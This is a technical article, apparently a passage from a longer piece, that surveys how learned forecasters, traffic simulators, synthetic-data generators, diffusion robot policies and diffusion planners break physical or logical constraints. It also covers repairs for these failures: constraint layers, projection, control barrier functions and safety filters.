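Pedestrian forecasters still predict collisions between people. *Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025) notes that most deep-learning forecasters treat people as points with no physical size. One exception represents each person as a disc with a radius of 0.2 m, but avoiding collisions can make it less accurate in dense crowds. In *Revisiting Numerical Forecasting Models for Language-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2026), five existing forecasters produce collisions in 2.2% to 3.0% of predictions on the recordings that Social GAN used. The best new method, which trains on a combination of rewards, reaches 2.1%. Combining the rewards by taking the largest made collisions more frequent than before the reward training. Kothari and Alahi used a different protocol, so these rates don't measure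 progress since 2022.

Traffic simulators have a similar problem on a larger scale. They generate the movements of all the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around a self-driving car under test. Researchers commonly compare them on the Waymo Open Sim Agents benchmark, which uses recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo. According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the company held no formal competition in 2026 but kept the leaderboards open.

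The benchmark's main score measures how closely simulated behaviour resembles recorded behaviour. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers run the simulator 32 times from the same recorded start. For features such as speed and distance to other road users, software sorts the simulated values into 20 bins and calculates how often they fall in the same bin as the recorded value. The score is high if the simulator made the recorded behaviour likely.

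*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses a nine-part version of the score in which collisions and road departures each count twice as much as any other part, together making up 4/11 of the weight, or about 36%. But these two parts also reward agreement with the recording. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a case in which sensor noise made a human driver's car appear to hit the edge of the road. Policies trained by reinforcement learning stayed on the road in every run and lost points on the benchmark for it. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) cites an analysis of an imaginary simulator that behaves exactly like the recorded humans but never collides or leaves the road. That simulator would score 0.72, while one that reproduced the recorded collision frequency would score 0.82.

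For comparison, the top three systems that Ahmadi and colleagues list all score about 0.786, within 0.0011 of each other. When they trained a simulator with a reward for fewer collisions and road departures, its score fell slightly, from 0.7804 to 0.7786. Training on the score itself raised it to 0.7830. They caution that scores may have levelled off partly because of flaws in the measure. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a simulator trained on 52 days of human driving got the highest score, 0.755, but collided more often than agents that had learned mainly by driving against copies of themselves.

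*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows both quantities together most clearly. Collisions occurred in 5.2% of recorded scenes, some of which may be recording errors, and in 15.7% of scenes generated by a leading simulator called CAT-K. The researchers added a learned evaluator that scores each candidate action between 0 and 1 by the scene it would lead to. The method then multiplies the action's probability by exp(β × score), where β sets the strength of the correction. This is guidance rather than a hard constraint, because the worst candidate loses at most a factor of e^β relative to the best, so its probability never reaches zero.

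The evaluator cut collisions to 10.8% of scenes, still twice the recorded rate, while the resemblance score fell from 0.7647 to 0.7189. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to the benchmark, which rewards matching the recordings even where they omit the reason for a driver's action. That is probably only part of the explanation. The average distance from the recorded paths fell from 3.9 to 3.5, but the distance of the closest run rose from 2.0 to 3.3. This suggests that the simulator's runs had become much more alike, and a good measure of realism should detect that loss of variety.

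Wang and colleagues trained the evaluator on simulator runs that began from recorded starting points, using written rules to label collisions and other failures. When they instead trained an evaluator on the original recordings, which contain few such failures, the collision rate rose to 19.9%, higher than with no evaluator.

Resemblance and safety can still improve together. *AutoWorld* (2026), which trains only by imitation, reports better realism than earlier methods on nuPlan, another driving dataset, and a collision figure of 8.14%, against 23.91% for the next-best method. But neither better imitation nor Wang and colleagues' evaluator guarantees that the next scene will be free of collisions.

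### Patient records that break simple rules

Software can check some constraints without knowing anything about the future or other people. In *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024) studied generators that produce rows of a table, such as artificial patient records, which people use to protect privacy or to train other models when real data is scarce. In a valid record, a patient's maximum haemoglobin level cannot be lower than the minimum. Every generator they tested produced records that broke rules like this one.

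They tested five generators on six datasets. Three were GANs. The fourth, TVAE, was a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress records and rebuild them. The fifth, GOGGLE, is designed to infer how the columns relate to each other. Each dataset had between 4 and 31 rules, all linear inequalities, and a record that broke any of them counted as a violation.

| Dataset | Lowest violation rate | Highest violation rate | With constraint layer |
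|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 3.0% | 11.1% | 0% |
| WiDS (patient records) | 78.2% | 99.9% | 0% |
| LCLD | 3.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Heloc | 41.6% | 57.0% | 0% |
| FSP | 63.7% | 74.3% | 0% |
| News | 44.8% | 72.6% | 0% |

On WiDS, four of the five generators broke a rule in more than 95% of records. GOGGLE, the exception, did so in 78.2%.

A generator can produce rates this high even if it rarely breaks any particular rule. If a record must satisfy 31 rules and breaks each with an independent probability of 10%, it breaks at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.9^31, or about 96%. Some records also leave no margin for error. A patient with a single haemoglobin test has the same maximum and minimum, which is exactly on the boundary of the rule. A generator that copies both values with small, independent and symmetric errors will put the maximum below the minimum half of the time, a problem it shares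 with the policy that copied stops exactly at the line.

### How the constraint layer works

Stoian and colleagues' repair is a constraint layer, a fixed calculation that takes each generated record and changes any values that break the rules. It handles the columns one at a time, in an order that the user chooses. Their worked example has two columns and two rules:

x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and x₂ − 5 > 0.

One can read x₁ as the maximum haemoglobin level and x₂ as the minimum, with an added rule that the minimum must exceed 5.

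Before generating anything, the software derives what the rules imply for x₁ alone. Adding the two inequalities eliminates x₂ and leaves x₁ − 5 > 0. The layer then sets x₁ using this derived rule, and sets x₂ using the original rules and the value that x₁ now has. At each column it calculates the lowest and highest permitted values and moves the generated value only if it lies outside them:

new value = min(max(generated value, lower bound), upper bound).

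If the bound itself is not allowed, as with "greater than 5", the layer goes past it by a small amount, 0.1 in the example.

Suppose the generator produces x₁ = 7 and x₂ = 3. The first value already exceeds 5, so it stays at 7. The second must be above 5 and no higher than 7, so the layer raises it to 5.1. If the generator produces 3 for both, the layer raises x₁ to 5.1 and then x₂ to 5.1. Without the derived rule, the layer would have left x₁ at 3, and no value of x₂ can be both above 5 and no higher than 3.

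Unlike projection, which engineers also use inside diffusion sampling, the layer does not always return the nearest valid record. If the only rule were x₁ ≥ x₂ and the generator produced x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 7, the layer would keep x₁ and lower x₂ to 3. Projection would move both to 5, a shorter distance overall. Stoian and colleagues guarantee only that no other valid record is at least as close in every column, apart from the tiny steps past strict bounds. This lets the user protect the columns that the generator gets right.

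They prove that the output satisfies every rule, provided the rules don't contradict each other. In their experiments the violation rate was zero for every generator, dataset and run. The layer usually added no more than 0.03 seconds to the time needed to generate 1,000 records.

The layer also improved the data somewhat. Stoian and colleagues trained other models on the synthetic records and tested them on real ones. When the layer was used during training, the average F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, rose for four of the five generators. The largest gain was from 0.344 to 0.409, and the one decline was from 0.517 to 0.516. Adding the layer only after training gave the same guarantee but left quality roughly unchanged.

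Like the policy that always stopped 5 m short of the line, the corrected records satisfied every listed rule but still did not look much like real data. Classifiers trained to separate them from real records achieved an average AUC of 0.90 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The guarantee covers only the rules that someone has written down. Stoian and colleagues chose datasets with at least three known rules, taken from existing descriptions or from their own expertise.

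### Either/or rules

Linear inequalities cannot express every useful constraint. Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Beyond the Convexity Assumption*, use a dataset of house sales in which any house with a zip code from 98006 to 98008 must cost more than $225,000. A $200,000 house is valid at 98003 and 98009, but the point halfway between them, a $200,000 house at 98006, is not. A set of linear inequalities cannot exclude the midpoint of two valid points, so it cannot express this rule. The braking example needs the same kind of rule to allow passing the obstacle on the left or on the right.

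Their new layer accepts rules joined by "or". For a single column, the permitted values may form several separate intervals, and the layer moves a value in a gap to the nearer edge. If an obstacle is a metre wide, a car aimed 0.4 m left of the obstacle's centre would be moved to 0.5 m left. That satisfies the rule with no margin, so an engineer would have to add one to the rule itself. With several columns, the layer again first works out what the rules imply for the earlier columns, although the number of derived rules can grow very quickly.

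Across five generators and five datasets, the unconstrained generators broke the rules in 7.1% to 100% of records. On the house sales data, all five broke them in every record. The 2024 layer, which could enforce only the linear rules, usually lowered the violation rate but left it above 50% in 5 of the 25 combinations. In two of these, the rate was higher than with no layer, in one case 81.9% instead of 70.4%. The new layer reduced the rate to zero in all 25 combinations.

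As an alternative, Stoian and Giunchiglia tried generating extra records and throwing away the invalid ones. This lowered the F1 score of models trained on the data in 17 of 20 comparisons, and on the house sales data it produced no usable records in 24 hours. The new layer raised the score in 19 of the 20 comparisons, by as much as 21.4 percentage points.

In principle, a layer of this kind could also keep predicted pedestrians apart. If each person is a disc with a radius of 0.2 m, two people don't overlap when their centers are at least 0.4 m apart either lengthwise or sideways. This is an either/or rule made of linear inequalities. A forecast for ten people over 12 time steps would need 540 such rules, one for each pair at each step, compared with at most 31 in the 2024 experiments. The layer would keep the predicted paths from colliding, but those paths could still differ from the ones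 the pedestrians actually take.

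## Two robot arms carrying a box under a diffusion policy

When two robot arms carry a box, their grippers must keep a fixed position relative to each other. This is an equality constraint, which requires a quantity to equal one particular value. If the grippers drift apart, the box falls, and if they move together, they squeeze it. *How Well do Diffusion Policies Learn Kinematic Constraint Manifolds?* (Foland, Cohn and colleagues, 2025) tests how closely a diffusion policy keeps to such a constraint when it learns from demonstrations that satisfy it almost perfectly. The policy's job is the ordinary task of moving a box from a table to a shelf, so it is not a fallback.

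Each arm has seven joints. The policy receives images from four cameras, the joint angles and the previous gripper commands. It predicts the next 16 actions from its last two observations, and the robot carries out the first eight before the policy predicts again. Each action contains a target angle for each of the 14 joints and a command for each gripper.

### Transform-locking

An operator recorded the demonstrations by steering the arms with a virtual reality headset and hand controllers. Nobody could hold the two grippers exactly fixed relative to each other by hand, so the researchers built a "transform-locking" mode. With the grippers in place around the box, the operator pressed a joystick to choose a leading arm, and the software stored the position and rotation of one gripper relative to the other. From then on the operator moved only the leading arm, and the software solved for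 joint angles that would keep the other gripper in the same relative position and rotation. If the second arm could not follow, for example because a joint had reached its limit, the software held the last valid position until a feasible command arrived.

Motion planners divide the work in a similar way. *Fast Coordinated Bimanual Motion Planning With Hard Constraints* (2026) plans for a leader and a follower because two arms and a rigidly held object form a closed loop, which must stay closed throughout the motion.

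With the lock on, the relative position of the grippers stayed within 10⁻¹⁰ m of the stored value, roughly the width of an atom, and their relative rotation stayed within 10⁻⁶ radians. So when a policy trained on these recordings breaks the constraint, errors in the demonstrations are not the cause.

### Measuring the commands as well as the outcome

A robot can deliver the box while breaking the constraint, because errors in the policy's commands may not fully reach the box. The low-level controller may not follow the commands exactly, the grippers may bend, and contact with the box pushes back on the arms. To exclude these effects, Foland and colleagues calculated the constraint error from the predicted actions. For each prediction made while the robot held the box, they measured how far each predicted action departed from the grippers' relative position (in centimetres) and orientation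 (in degrees) in the latest observation.

The check covered only the predicted actions, not the robot's smooth motion from one to the next. The joint angles halfway between two valid sets may not be valid.

The error measure resets with every prediction. The policy has no record of the original grasp, so the researchers required it only to preserve the relation it had just observed. If the grippers slip by 5 mm and the policy then preserves the slipped relation perfectly, its error from that point on is zero. The error figures therefore exclude drift that has built up since the robot picked up the box.

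### More data and cleaner data

The researchers collected 200 demonstrations in simulation. Some were short recovery episodes, added after a policy trained on the first 100 had revealed common failures. They then made three noisier copies of the data by disturbing the gripper commands while the box was in transit. The disturbance Z followed

dZ = −0.01 Z dt + η dW,

where dW is a small random push, η sets its strength, and the first term pulls the disturbance back towards zero. The result wanders slowly, more like an unsteady hand than like static. The highest noise level was the most that the demonstrations could bear and still complete the task.

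The 16 policies cover every combination of four noise levels and four dataset sizes, and each policy ran in 200 simulated trials. The table shows the average position error of their predictions.

| Average error in the demonstrations | 50 demonstrations | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 1.38 cm | 1.32 cm | 1.24 cm | 1.22 cm |
| 0.40 cm | 1.44 cm | 1.35 cm | 1.28 cm | 1.22 cm |
| 1.01 cm | 1.61 cm | 1.36 cm | 1.27 cm | 1.27 cm |
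| 2.02 cm | 1.74 cm | 1.48 cm | 1.44 cm | 1.30 cm |

Even with 200 clean demonstrations, the policy was off by an average of 1.22 cm and 1.80°. With 50, it was off by 1.38 cm and 2.04°, so four times as much data reduced the position error by only 12%. If each further quadrupling reduced it by the same proportion, reaching 1 mm would take about 20 more quadruplings. Four dataset sizes are a weak basis for this extrapolation, but nothing in the results suggests that the error is quickly approaching zero.

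Noise did more harm when data was scarce. Going from the clean data to the noisiest data raised the position error by 26% with 50 demonstrations and by 6.6% with 200. Foland and colleagues conjecture that a policy with enough data averages out disturbances that are equally likely in either direction.

The error measure may also understate the effect of noise. A slowly wandering disturbance changes little within a single prediction, and the measure restarts with the next one. The task results are consistent with this. The policy trained on 50 clean demonstrations delivered the box with both grippers more often than the policy trained on 200 of the noisiest, although its measured error was higher (1.38 cm against 1.30 cm). Drift over the whole journey could explain this, but the experiment did not test it.

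Policies trained at the lowest noise level completed the task as often as those trained on clean data, or slightly more often. A little variety in the demonstrations may have prepared them for situations that the clean data didn't include.

The researchers also thought the shape of the constraint might matter. In terms of joint angles, the valid configurations form a curved surface, and the midpoint between two valid configurations generally lies off it, just as the midpoint between two points on a circle lies inside the circle. A policy that blends demonstrations might then do worse where the surface bends more. To check, they computed the Kretschmann scalar, a standard measure of curvature, along each run. Its average correlation with the error was −0.10, and no policy's correlation was stronger than −0.17. The curvature along a run also barely predicted whether the box arrived. They suggest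 that this single number may miss the bending that matters in the small part of the surface the robot visits.

### Why a diffusion policy misses an exact surface

The 14 joint angles define a 14-dimensional space. Fixing the relative position and rotation of the grippers removes six dimensions and leaves an eight-dimensional surface. This surface has no volume in the larger space, just as a perfectly thin sheet has none in a room, so a distribution spread through the whole space gives it zero probability.

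Suppose one of the six quantities has a normally distributed error, centred on the right value, with a standard deviation σ of 1 cm. For a small tolerance t,

P(error within t) ≈ 0.8 × t/σ.

With a tolerance of 1 mm, the policy succeeds about 8% of the time. With the demonstrations' tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ m, it succeeds about eight times in a billion, and with no tolerance it never succeeds. The robot also has to get all six quantities right at once. If each must fall within a tenth of its own standard deviation and the errors are independent, the chance of success is 0.08⁶, about one in four million.

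A diffusion model starts from noise that fills every dimension and has to move it onto the surface. Keegan and Ruthotto (2026), in *Manifold-Aware Perturbations for Constrained Generative Modeling*, explain why the last steps are difficult. Near the surface, a perfect model would apply a correction (the "score") of about d/s², where d is the distance from the surface and s is the remaining noise. Since d is typically about as large as s, the correction is about 1/s, which grows without limit as the noise disappears and can make sampling unstable.

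The effect is easy to find in images. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Generative Models with Hard Linear Equality Constraints*, adjusted the images in four collections to satisfy an equation for overall brightness, then trained standard diffusion models on them. At least 99.9% of the generated images violated the equation, yet they looked about as realistic as images from a model constrained to satisfy it. On one collection, the standard measure of distance from real images (FID, where lower is better) was 4.17 for the ordinary model and 3.81 for the constrained one. Their method for enforcing the equation restricts sampling to outputs that satisfy it. This requires a linear equation, but the equation for two arms is not linear in the joint angles.

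Besides leaving some noise, a diffusion model may learn a surface that is itself slightly displaced, whereas the policy that copied stops at an exact line at least had the right target. *Exploring the Intrinsic Geometry of Diffusion Models with Constrained Inverse Kinematics* (Rogel Garcia, Kyaw and Kelly, 2026) trained one model for each of two single arms, using about 1.8 million valid configurations per arm from an exact solver. The models learned the right number of directions in which an arm can move without breaking each constraint, but their average position errors ranged from 3.9 to 13.4 mm, depending on the arm and the constraint.

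The researchers then pulled the outputs onto the surface that each model had learned, without using the constraint's equation. This cut the average position errors to between 0.7 and 6.1 mm. But when they started from exact solutions displaced by only 1 mm, the same procedure increased the error for six of the seven kinds of constraint. When the constraint fixed the gripper's position, the typical error grew from 1 mm to 2.5 mm. More careful sampling would not have helped there, because the surface the model had learned was in the wrong place. A conventional correction that used the true equation brought the generated configurations to zero error.

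### How the robot succeeded anyway

Foland and colleagues repeated the task on real arms with a policy trained on 100 demonstrations. The policy succeeded in 73% of trials, made up of 60% in which both grippers held the box all the way and 13% in which one gripper lost its hold. The robot dropped the box in 8% of trials and never picked it up in 19%. The average constraint error was 0.81 cm and 1.04°.

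Most failures had little to do with the constraint. The robot sometimes had to push the box into position before grasping it, and the box was slim and light enough to topple. Most drops happened because pushing had left the robot with a poor grasp, which made it miss the shelf. Errors of nearly a centimetre in the grippers' relative position seldom ended a run.

The researchers credit compliant grippers, which give way when the arms pull slightly against each other, and a strong grip, which keeps the box from slipping. They also point out that a policy could deliver the box while pressing on it hard enough to damage it, and the success rate would not reflect the damage.

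The force an error produces depends on stiffness. For a rough estimate, the grippers and the box can be treated as a spring, with the whole 0.81 cm error along the line between the grippers. At a stiffness of 1 newton per millimetre, the error adds about 8 newtons, roughly the weight of a bag of sugar. At 100 newtons per millimetre, it adds 810 newtons, about the weight of an adult. *Cooperative Manipulation via Internal Force Regulation* (2019) describes such forces for arms that grip an object rigidly. The forces cancel out, so they don't move the object, but the stress inside it may damage it. For example, a glass panel could crack even if it followed the correct path to the shelf.

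Stiff grippers or a brittle load would therefore remove this tolerance. Other tasks with the same kind of constraint may also lack it. Foland and colleagues mention legged robots, which must keep their ground contact points in a fixed relation to stay stable.

Newer two-arm policies can also succeed more often without becoming more accurate. *GRASP* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained one by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, and added a penalty for errors in each gripper's position and in the relation between the two. The average distance from the demonstrated path fell from 5.3 to 4.6 mm, and success on 50 simulated tasks rose from 64.1% to 67.7%. Training the policy to attend to the relevant parts of the image as well raised success to 79.2%, but the average error stayed at 4.6 mm. That average compares each gripper with its own path, so it does not measure how well the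 grippers kept their positions relative to each other. If each gripper is 4.6 mm off, their relative error can range from zero, when both are off in the same direction, to 9.2 mm, when they are off in opposite directions.

Two recent benchmarks, *SafeStage* (2026) and *MANIGUARD* (2026), address the problem by counting successful runs that broke a safety condition separately from those that did not. An equality constraint also needs a tolerance, because with zero tolerance practically every run of a learned policy is a violation. The tolerance should be based on the force that the grippers and the load can bear. If an engineer instead sets it to allow any error that still lets the robot finish, the violation rate will add no information beyond the success rate.

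### What carries over to a fallback

Foland and colleagues studied one task and one kind of command, target joint angles. They did not test commands given as gripper positions, which would make the constraint flat instead of curved, and they did not compare diffusion with other imitation learning methods. It is therefore impossible to tell from their results how much of the error is due to diffusion itself.

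A fallback would have to meet the same constraint, though. A policy that learned to lower the box to the nearest surface when a camera fails would have to keep the grippers together as exactly as the ordinary policy does, probably with fewer demonstrations to learn from, and the errors above were largest with the fewest demonstrations. The fallback may also take over after the grip has slipped, in which case a policy that preserves only the relation it has just observed would preserve the slip.

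The demonstration software already contained a simpler fallback, stopping and holding the last valid position. If both arms can stop together, this keeps the grippers' relative position fixed without any learning, and it is enough when the robot can safely wait with the box in the air. If the box has to move, an engineer could use transform-locking while the fallback runs, in which the policy commands one arm and software calculates the matching command for the other. The second arm will sometimes be unable to follow, so the robot must still be able to stop. The lock also corrects only the grippers' relative position. If the leading arm is a centimetre off, the box will be too, and it may hit the shelf.

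## Repairing diffusion plans that cross obstacles

A robot avoiding an obstacle has more room for error than two arms holding a box, because it can pass at any distance that leaves a gap. Diffusion models violate this kind of constraint too. A diffusion planner generates a whole path at once, and a separate controller then follows it. In *SafeDiffuser*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) show a diffusion planner whose path through a maze from start to goal looks plausible but crosses a region the robot must not enter.

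Engineers have tried to repair paths that cross obstacles by correcting them during generation, correcting them afterwards, or training the model further. The planners and policies below do ordinary tasks such as navigating, driving and handling objects, but a learned fallback that has to plan a path to a safe stop could use the same repairs.

### How the maze planner makes a path

The planner receives the start and the goal and begins with 384 random points. Over 256 denoising steps, it moves these points into a path like those in the training recordings.

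Nothing in this process depends on where the forbidden region is. Even the recorded paths crossed it freely, because Xiao and colleagues added the obstacles after training. One obstacle was an ellipse, so a point (x, y) on the path is valid if

b = ((x − x₀)/p)² + ((y − y₀)/q)² − 1 ≥ 0,

where (x₀, y₀) is the centre of the ellipse and p and q set its width and height. The value of b is 0 on the edge and −1 at the centre. Over 100 runs, the lowest value on any path was −0.983, so at least one path went almost through the middle.

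Plans can also cross obstacles that are not new. In another maze, the recorded paths never crossed the walls, but some of the planner's paths did.

### Guidance

With guidance, software finds any points inside an obstacle after each denoising step and nudges them in the direction that increases b. The next denoising step may move them back into the obstacle.

In the maze, guidance improved the worst value for the ellipse only from −0.983 to −0.789, and the worst value for a second, squarer obstacle worsened from −0.894 to −0.979. The task score, which rewards the robot for being near the goal, dropped from 1.60 to 0.38. Xiao and colleagues explain that points keep re-entering the obstacles, so the nudges continue throughout the denoising and disrupt it.

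Guidance can work much better on other tasks. *DiRecT* (Giaretta, Li and Azizan, 2026) tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pass six pillars and some obstacles added after training. Guidance raised the share of safe runs from 6% to 88%. The method does not identify in advance which runs will be unsafe.

### Projection at each denoising step

Software can instead project the path onto the nearest valid one after every denoising step. The last step ends with a projection, so the finished path is valid if the software can find a valid path. The constraint layer for tables gives a similar guarantee with a simpler calculation.

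The trouble comes from projecting early, when the path is still mostly noise. The constraint applies only to the finished path, and a noisy one may be closest to a valid path that no demonstrator would have taken. *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints* (Jung, Mishra et al., 2025) demonstrates this with training data that forms a ring and a constraint that rules out most of it. Projection produced only valid samples, but 31 of 64 lay far outside the ring. Early projections had moved them to a valid area away from the data, and later steps didn't bring them back. The paper's own method, JM2D, produced 60 valid samples out of 64, all within the ring.

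Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, in *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control*, point out that projection can also make a path jerky.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how quickly a system may approach danger. Let h be a function of the system's state that is at least zero when the state is safe, such as the distance to a line on the road. In discrete time, the inequality is

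h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(current state), with 0 < α ≤ 1.

If a car is 10 m from the line and α is 0.2, it must be at least 0.8 × 10 = 8 m away after the next step. The step after that can bring it as close as 6.4 m, and so on, so the car never crosses the line.

A function h qualifies as a control barrier function only if, from every safe state, the system has some permitted action that satisfies the inequality. Plain distance fails this test if the car is on ice and even full braking would leave it only 7 m away. The engineer then needs a function that also accounts for speed.

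SafeDiffuser applies the same idea to denoising instead of driving. The "state" is the position of a point on the path, and the "action" is the movement of that point during a denoising step. After each ordinary step, a solver finds the smallest change to these movements for which every point satisfies

rate of change of b ≥ −ε(b − γ),

with ε = 1 and γ = 0.01 in the maze. For a point inside the obstacle, b is negative and the right-hand side is positive, so the point has to move outwards. Xiao and colleagues prove that every point ends with b ≥ 0. In their 100 runs the lowest value was 0.010 for both obstacles, and the task score fell only slightly, from 1.60 to 1.52. Correcting the path only at the last denoising step could leave points inside an obstacle, but correcting it at the last three was enough.

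The proof is possible partly because the solver can move each point on a planned path as far as necessary, without the physical limits on a robot's movement. Two neighbouring points can therefore end up on opposite sides of an obstacle. Both points satisfy the safety constraint, but a robot would have to drive through the obstacle to get from one to the other. Xiao and colleagues use the term "local trap" for a point that is stuck on an obstacle's edge, far from the point before it. The basic version of SafeDiffuser produced at least one trap in every run. Versions that loosen the constraint during early denoising still produced at least one in 36% to 48% of runs.

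### Valid plans and safe motion

Papers often use "safe" for three different properties:

- **The drawn plan satisfies the constraint.** Every point on the path lies outside the obstacles.
- **The robot can execute the plan.** Some sequence of permitted actions takes it from each point to the next.
- **The executed motion satisfies the constraint.** The robot hits nothing on the way.

SafeDiffuser's proof covers only the generated plan. Even a valid plan that the robot could follow may end in a collision if the controller tracks it badly or an obstacle moves.

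Giaretta and colleagues measured how a ball moved through a maze with obstacles added after training. Each method produced one plan, and a simple controller steered the ball along it without replanning. The table gives results for two obstacle layouts, with 100 runs each.

| Method | Safe runs, broad layout | Safe runs, narrow layout | Task score, narrow layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion planner | 0% | 0% | 1.60 |
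| Guidance | 4% | 0% | 1.62 |
| Projection at each step | 22% | 78% | 0.16 |
| SafeDiffuser, basic version | 4% | 0% | 0.74 |
| DiRecT | 97% | 94% | 1.62 |

In the broad layout, the ball spent an average of 66 time steps inside obstacles with SafeDiffuser, compared with 46 with the ordinary planner. Local traps could explain this, though Giaretta and colleagues adapted the older methods to their own test, which may have affected the results. Projection kept most runs safe in the narrow layout, but its low score shows that the ball rarely stayed near the goal.

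DiRecT leaves the noisy path free to cross obstacles. At each step it does the following:

1. It carries out an ordinary denoising step.
2. The network predicts the finished plan from the result.
3. A solver finds the valid plan closest to that prediction.
4. Software shifts the noisy path by the same correction, scaled to the current noise level.

DiRecT ends by returning the solver's last plan, which is valid if the solver found a solution, but the proof doesn't cover the ball's motion. To make the plan easier to follow, Giaretta and colleagues added another constraint, an approximate model of the ball's motion fitted to the training data.

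The method took 18 seconds per plan in the broad layout and 98 seconds in the narrow one, compared with 0.3 seconds for the ordinary planner. Either delay is too long for a car that has just lost its cameras. On the robot arm, planning took 0.7 seconds, and all 100 runs were safe and reached the target. A system with a true violation rate of 3% would still produce 100 safe runs in a row about 5% of the time.

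### Plans that the robot can follow

Huang, Lederer and colleagues (2026), in *SAD-Flower*, build the robot's abilities into the repair. Their planner uses flow matching, the relative of diffusion that also appeared in the two-arm experiments. It generates both states (such as positions and speeds) and the actions that should lead from each state to the next. Control barrier functions keep the states away from obstacles and the actions within the robot's limits. A further function measures how far the plan departs from the robot's dynamics:

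V = ½ × sum over steps of |planned state − state that the previous action would produce|².

V is zero only if the planned actions lead to the planned states. During the later part of generation, a solver makes the smallest change to how the plan develops that satisfies the barrier conditions and brings V towards zero. These requirements tighten towards the end of generation. Huang and colleagues prove that the finished plan meets them all if the solver can find a solution at every moment.

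In the larger of two mazes, both SafeDiffuser and SAD-Flower produced plans with no obstacle violations, but SafeDiffuser's plans included actions that the robot was not allowed to take. Actions were limited to 0.1 in either direction, and the worst action in a SafeDiffuser plan exceeded that limit by 0.09 on average. SAD-Flower's plans never exceeded it, and they scored higher when executed, 1.69 against 1.20. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot had to keep its body below a set height, which conflicts with hopping fast. SAD-Flower again had no violations, but it scored 0.93, against 1.02 for the same kind of planner without constraints.

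These violation figures are for generated plans. The method also needs a model of the robot's dynamics, either from a simulator or learned from data. When Huang and colleagues trained that model for Hopper on 1% of the recordings, the plans still satisfied every safety constraint, but violations appeared when they used 0.1%. Plans generated in too few steps were jittery but still avoided the obstacles.

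Huang and colleagues also tried generating several plans and discarding the invalid ones. In the larger maze, this left an average violation of 0.16, compared with 0.37 without any check. The model's training had not included the new obstacles, so it produced valid plans too rarely for this method to be reliable.

### Filters that check the finished plan

Engineers can also leave the diffusion model unchanged and add a safety filter after it. A common design applies a control barrier function to the robot's real motion. At each moment, the filter selects the action closest to the proposed one from those that satisfy the barrier function's inequality. If the model of the robot's motion is accurate and such an action always exists, the executed motion stays safe.

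But the correction can push the robot into positions outside the policy's training data. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a real robot arm that sorted blocks beside a person's moving hand. When the hand came close, the filter pushed the arm aside into positions that the demonstrations didn't cover. The diffusion policy often failed to recover, and the arm completed the task in only 43% of runs.

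Römer and colleagues' alternative, path-consistent filtering, changes the robot's speed but not its path. The policy proposes a short sequence of actions, which software turns into a timed path. Up to 1,000 times a second, the filter checks whether the robot can safely continue along the path for a moment and then brake to a stop without leaving it. It calculates every position that the robot and the person could reach in that time, given limits on the person's speed and acceleration and on the measurement errors. If the two could not come into contact, the robot continues; otherwise, it carries out the last stop that passed the check. The drone that stored a fallback plan before every step used the same principle, though here the stop is designed rather than learned.

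Römer and colleagues gave the policy camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so that slow motion would not be out of distribution. With this filter, the arm completed the sorting task in 80% of runs.

They also tested the filter on handing over blocks and on feeding. Across these two tasks and sorting, with 30 runs per combination of task and policy, the robot completed 79% of runs without the filter and 80% with it. The filter reduced the share of runs that broke the safety constraint at some point from 100% to zero. The robot could break the constraint without hitting anything. In sorting, for example, it did so if it was still moving when a collision was possible. In the feeding measurements, a printed face with a hole for a mouth stood in for a person.

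The guarantee fails if a person moves faster than the assumed limit. The filter also cannot steer around an obstacle that stays on the path, so the robot waits until the policy proposes another route. Römer and colleagues leave that problem to future work. Stopping also would not have protected the hospital robot from the stretchers coming towards it.

### Planning with the backup in mind

A filter can only choose among the corrections available to it. If a planner heads into a narrow gap that the backup manoeuvre cannot escape, the filter must keep interrupting the planner. JM2D therefore generates the plan and the backup action together. At each denoising step, it produces several candidates for each and scores every pair by how well the plan and backup fit together, giving zero to any pair that breaks the constraint. It then moves both the plan and the backup towards the best-scoring pairs.

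This doesn't guarantee a valid result, so Jung and colleagues correct any invalid pair with a separate optimisation at the end. They compared JM2D with RAIL, which only filters each plan after the planner finishes it, in a maze whose walls they thickened after training. Neither method caused a collision. With a good backup manoeuvre, the robot reached the goal safely in 94% of 50 runs with JM2D and 90% with RAIL, a difference of two runs. The filter intervened in 24% of time steps with JM2D and 52% with RAIL. When the backup could accelerate in only some directions, the gap in success grew, in one case to 88% with JM2D and 60% with RAIL.

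On the robot-arm task with pillars, Jung and colleagues compared JM2D without a backup against a projection method called DPCC. DPCC did better in one obstacle layout, with 87% safe successes against 77%. In a cluttered layout, DPCC never succeeded, while JM2D did in 75% of runs. DPCC adds a margin around each obstacle to allow for errors in its model of the motion, and in the cluttered layout these margins closed the gaps between obstacles. Giaretta and colleagues used the same simulated arm but added different obstacles, so their 100% for DiRecT does not show that it is better than JM2D.

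### Correcting the speed of a car

Ku and Lyu (2026) argue in *PC-Diffuser* that a driving planner should check the motion the car will execute, not the points on a half-finished plan. At each denoising step, their system simulates a controller driving a car along the network's prediction of the finished plan. It keeps the steering from that simulation but changes the speed wherever a control barrier function requires it. The system then adds noise back to the corrected trajectory and continues denoising, which lets the planner adapt to the correction.

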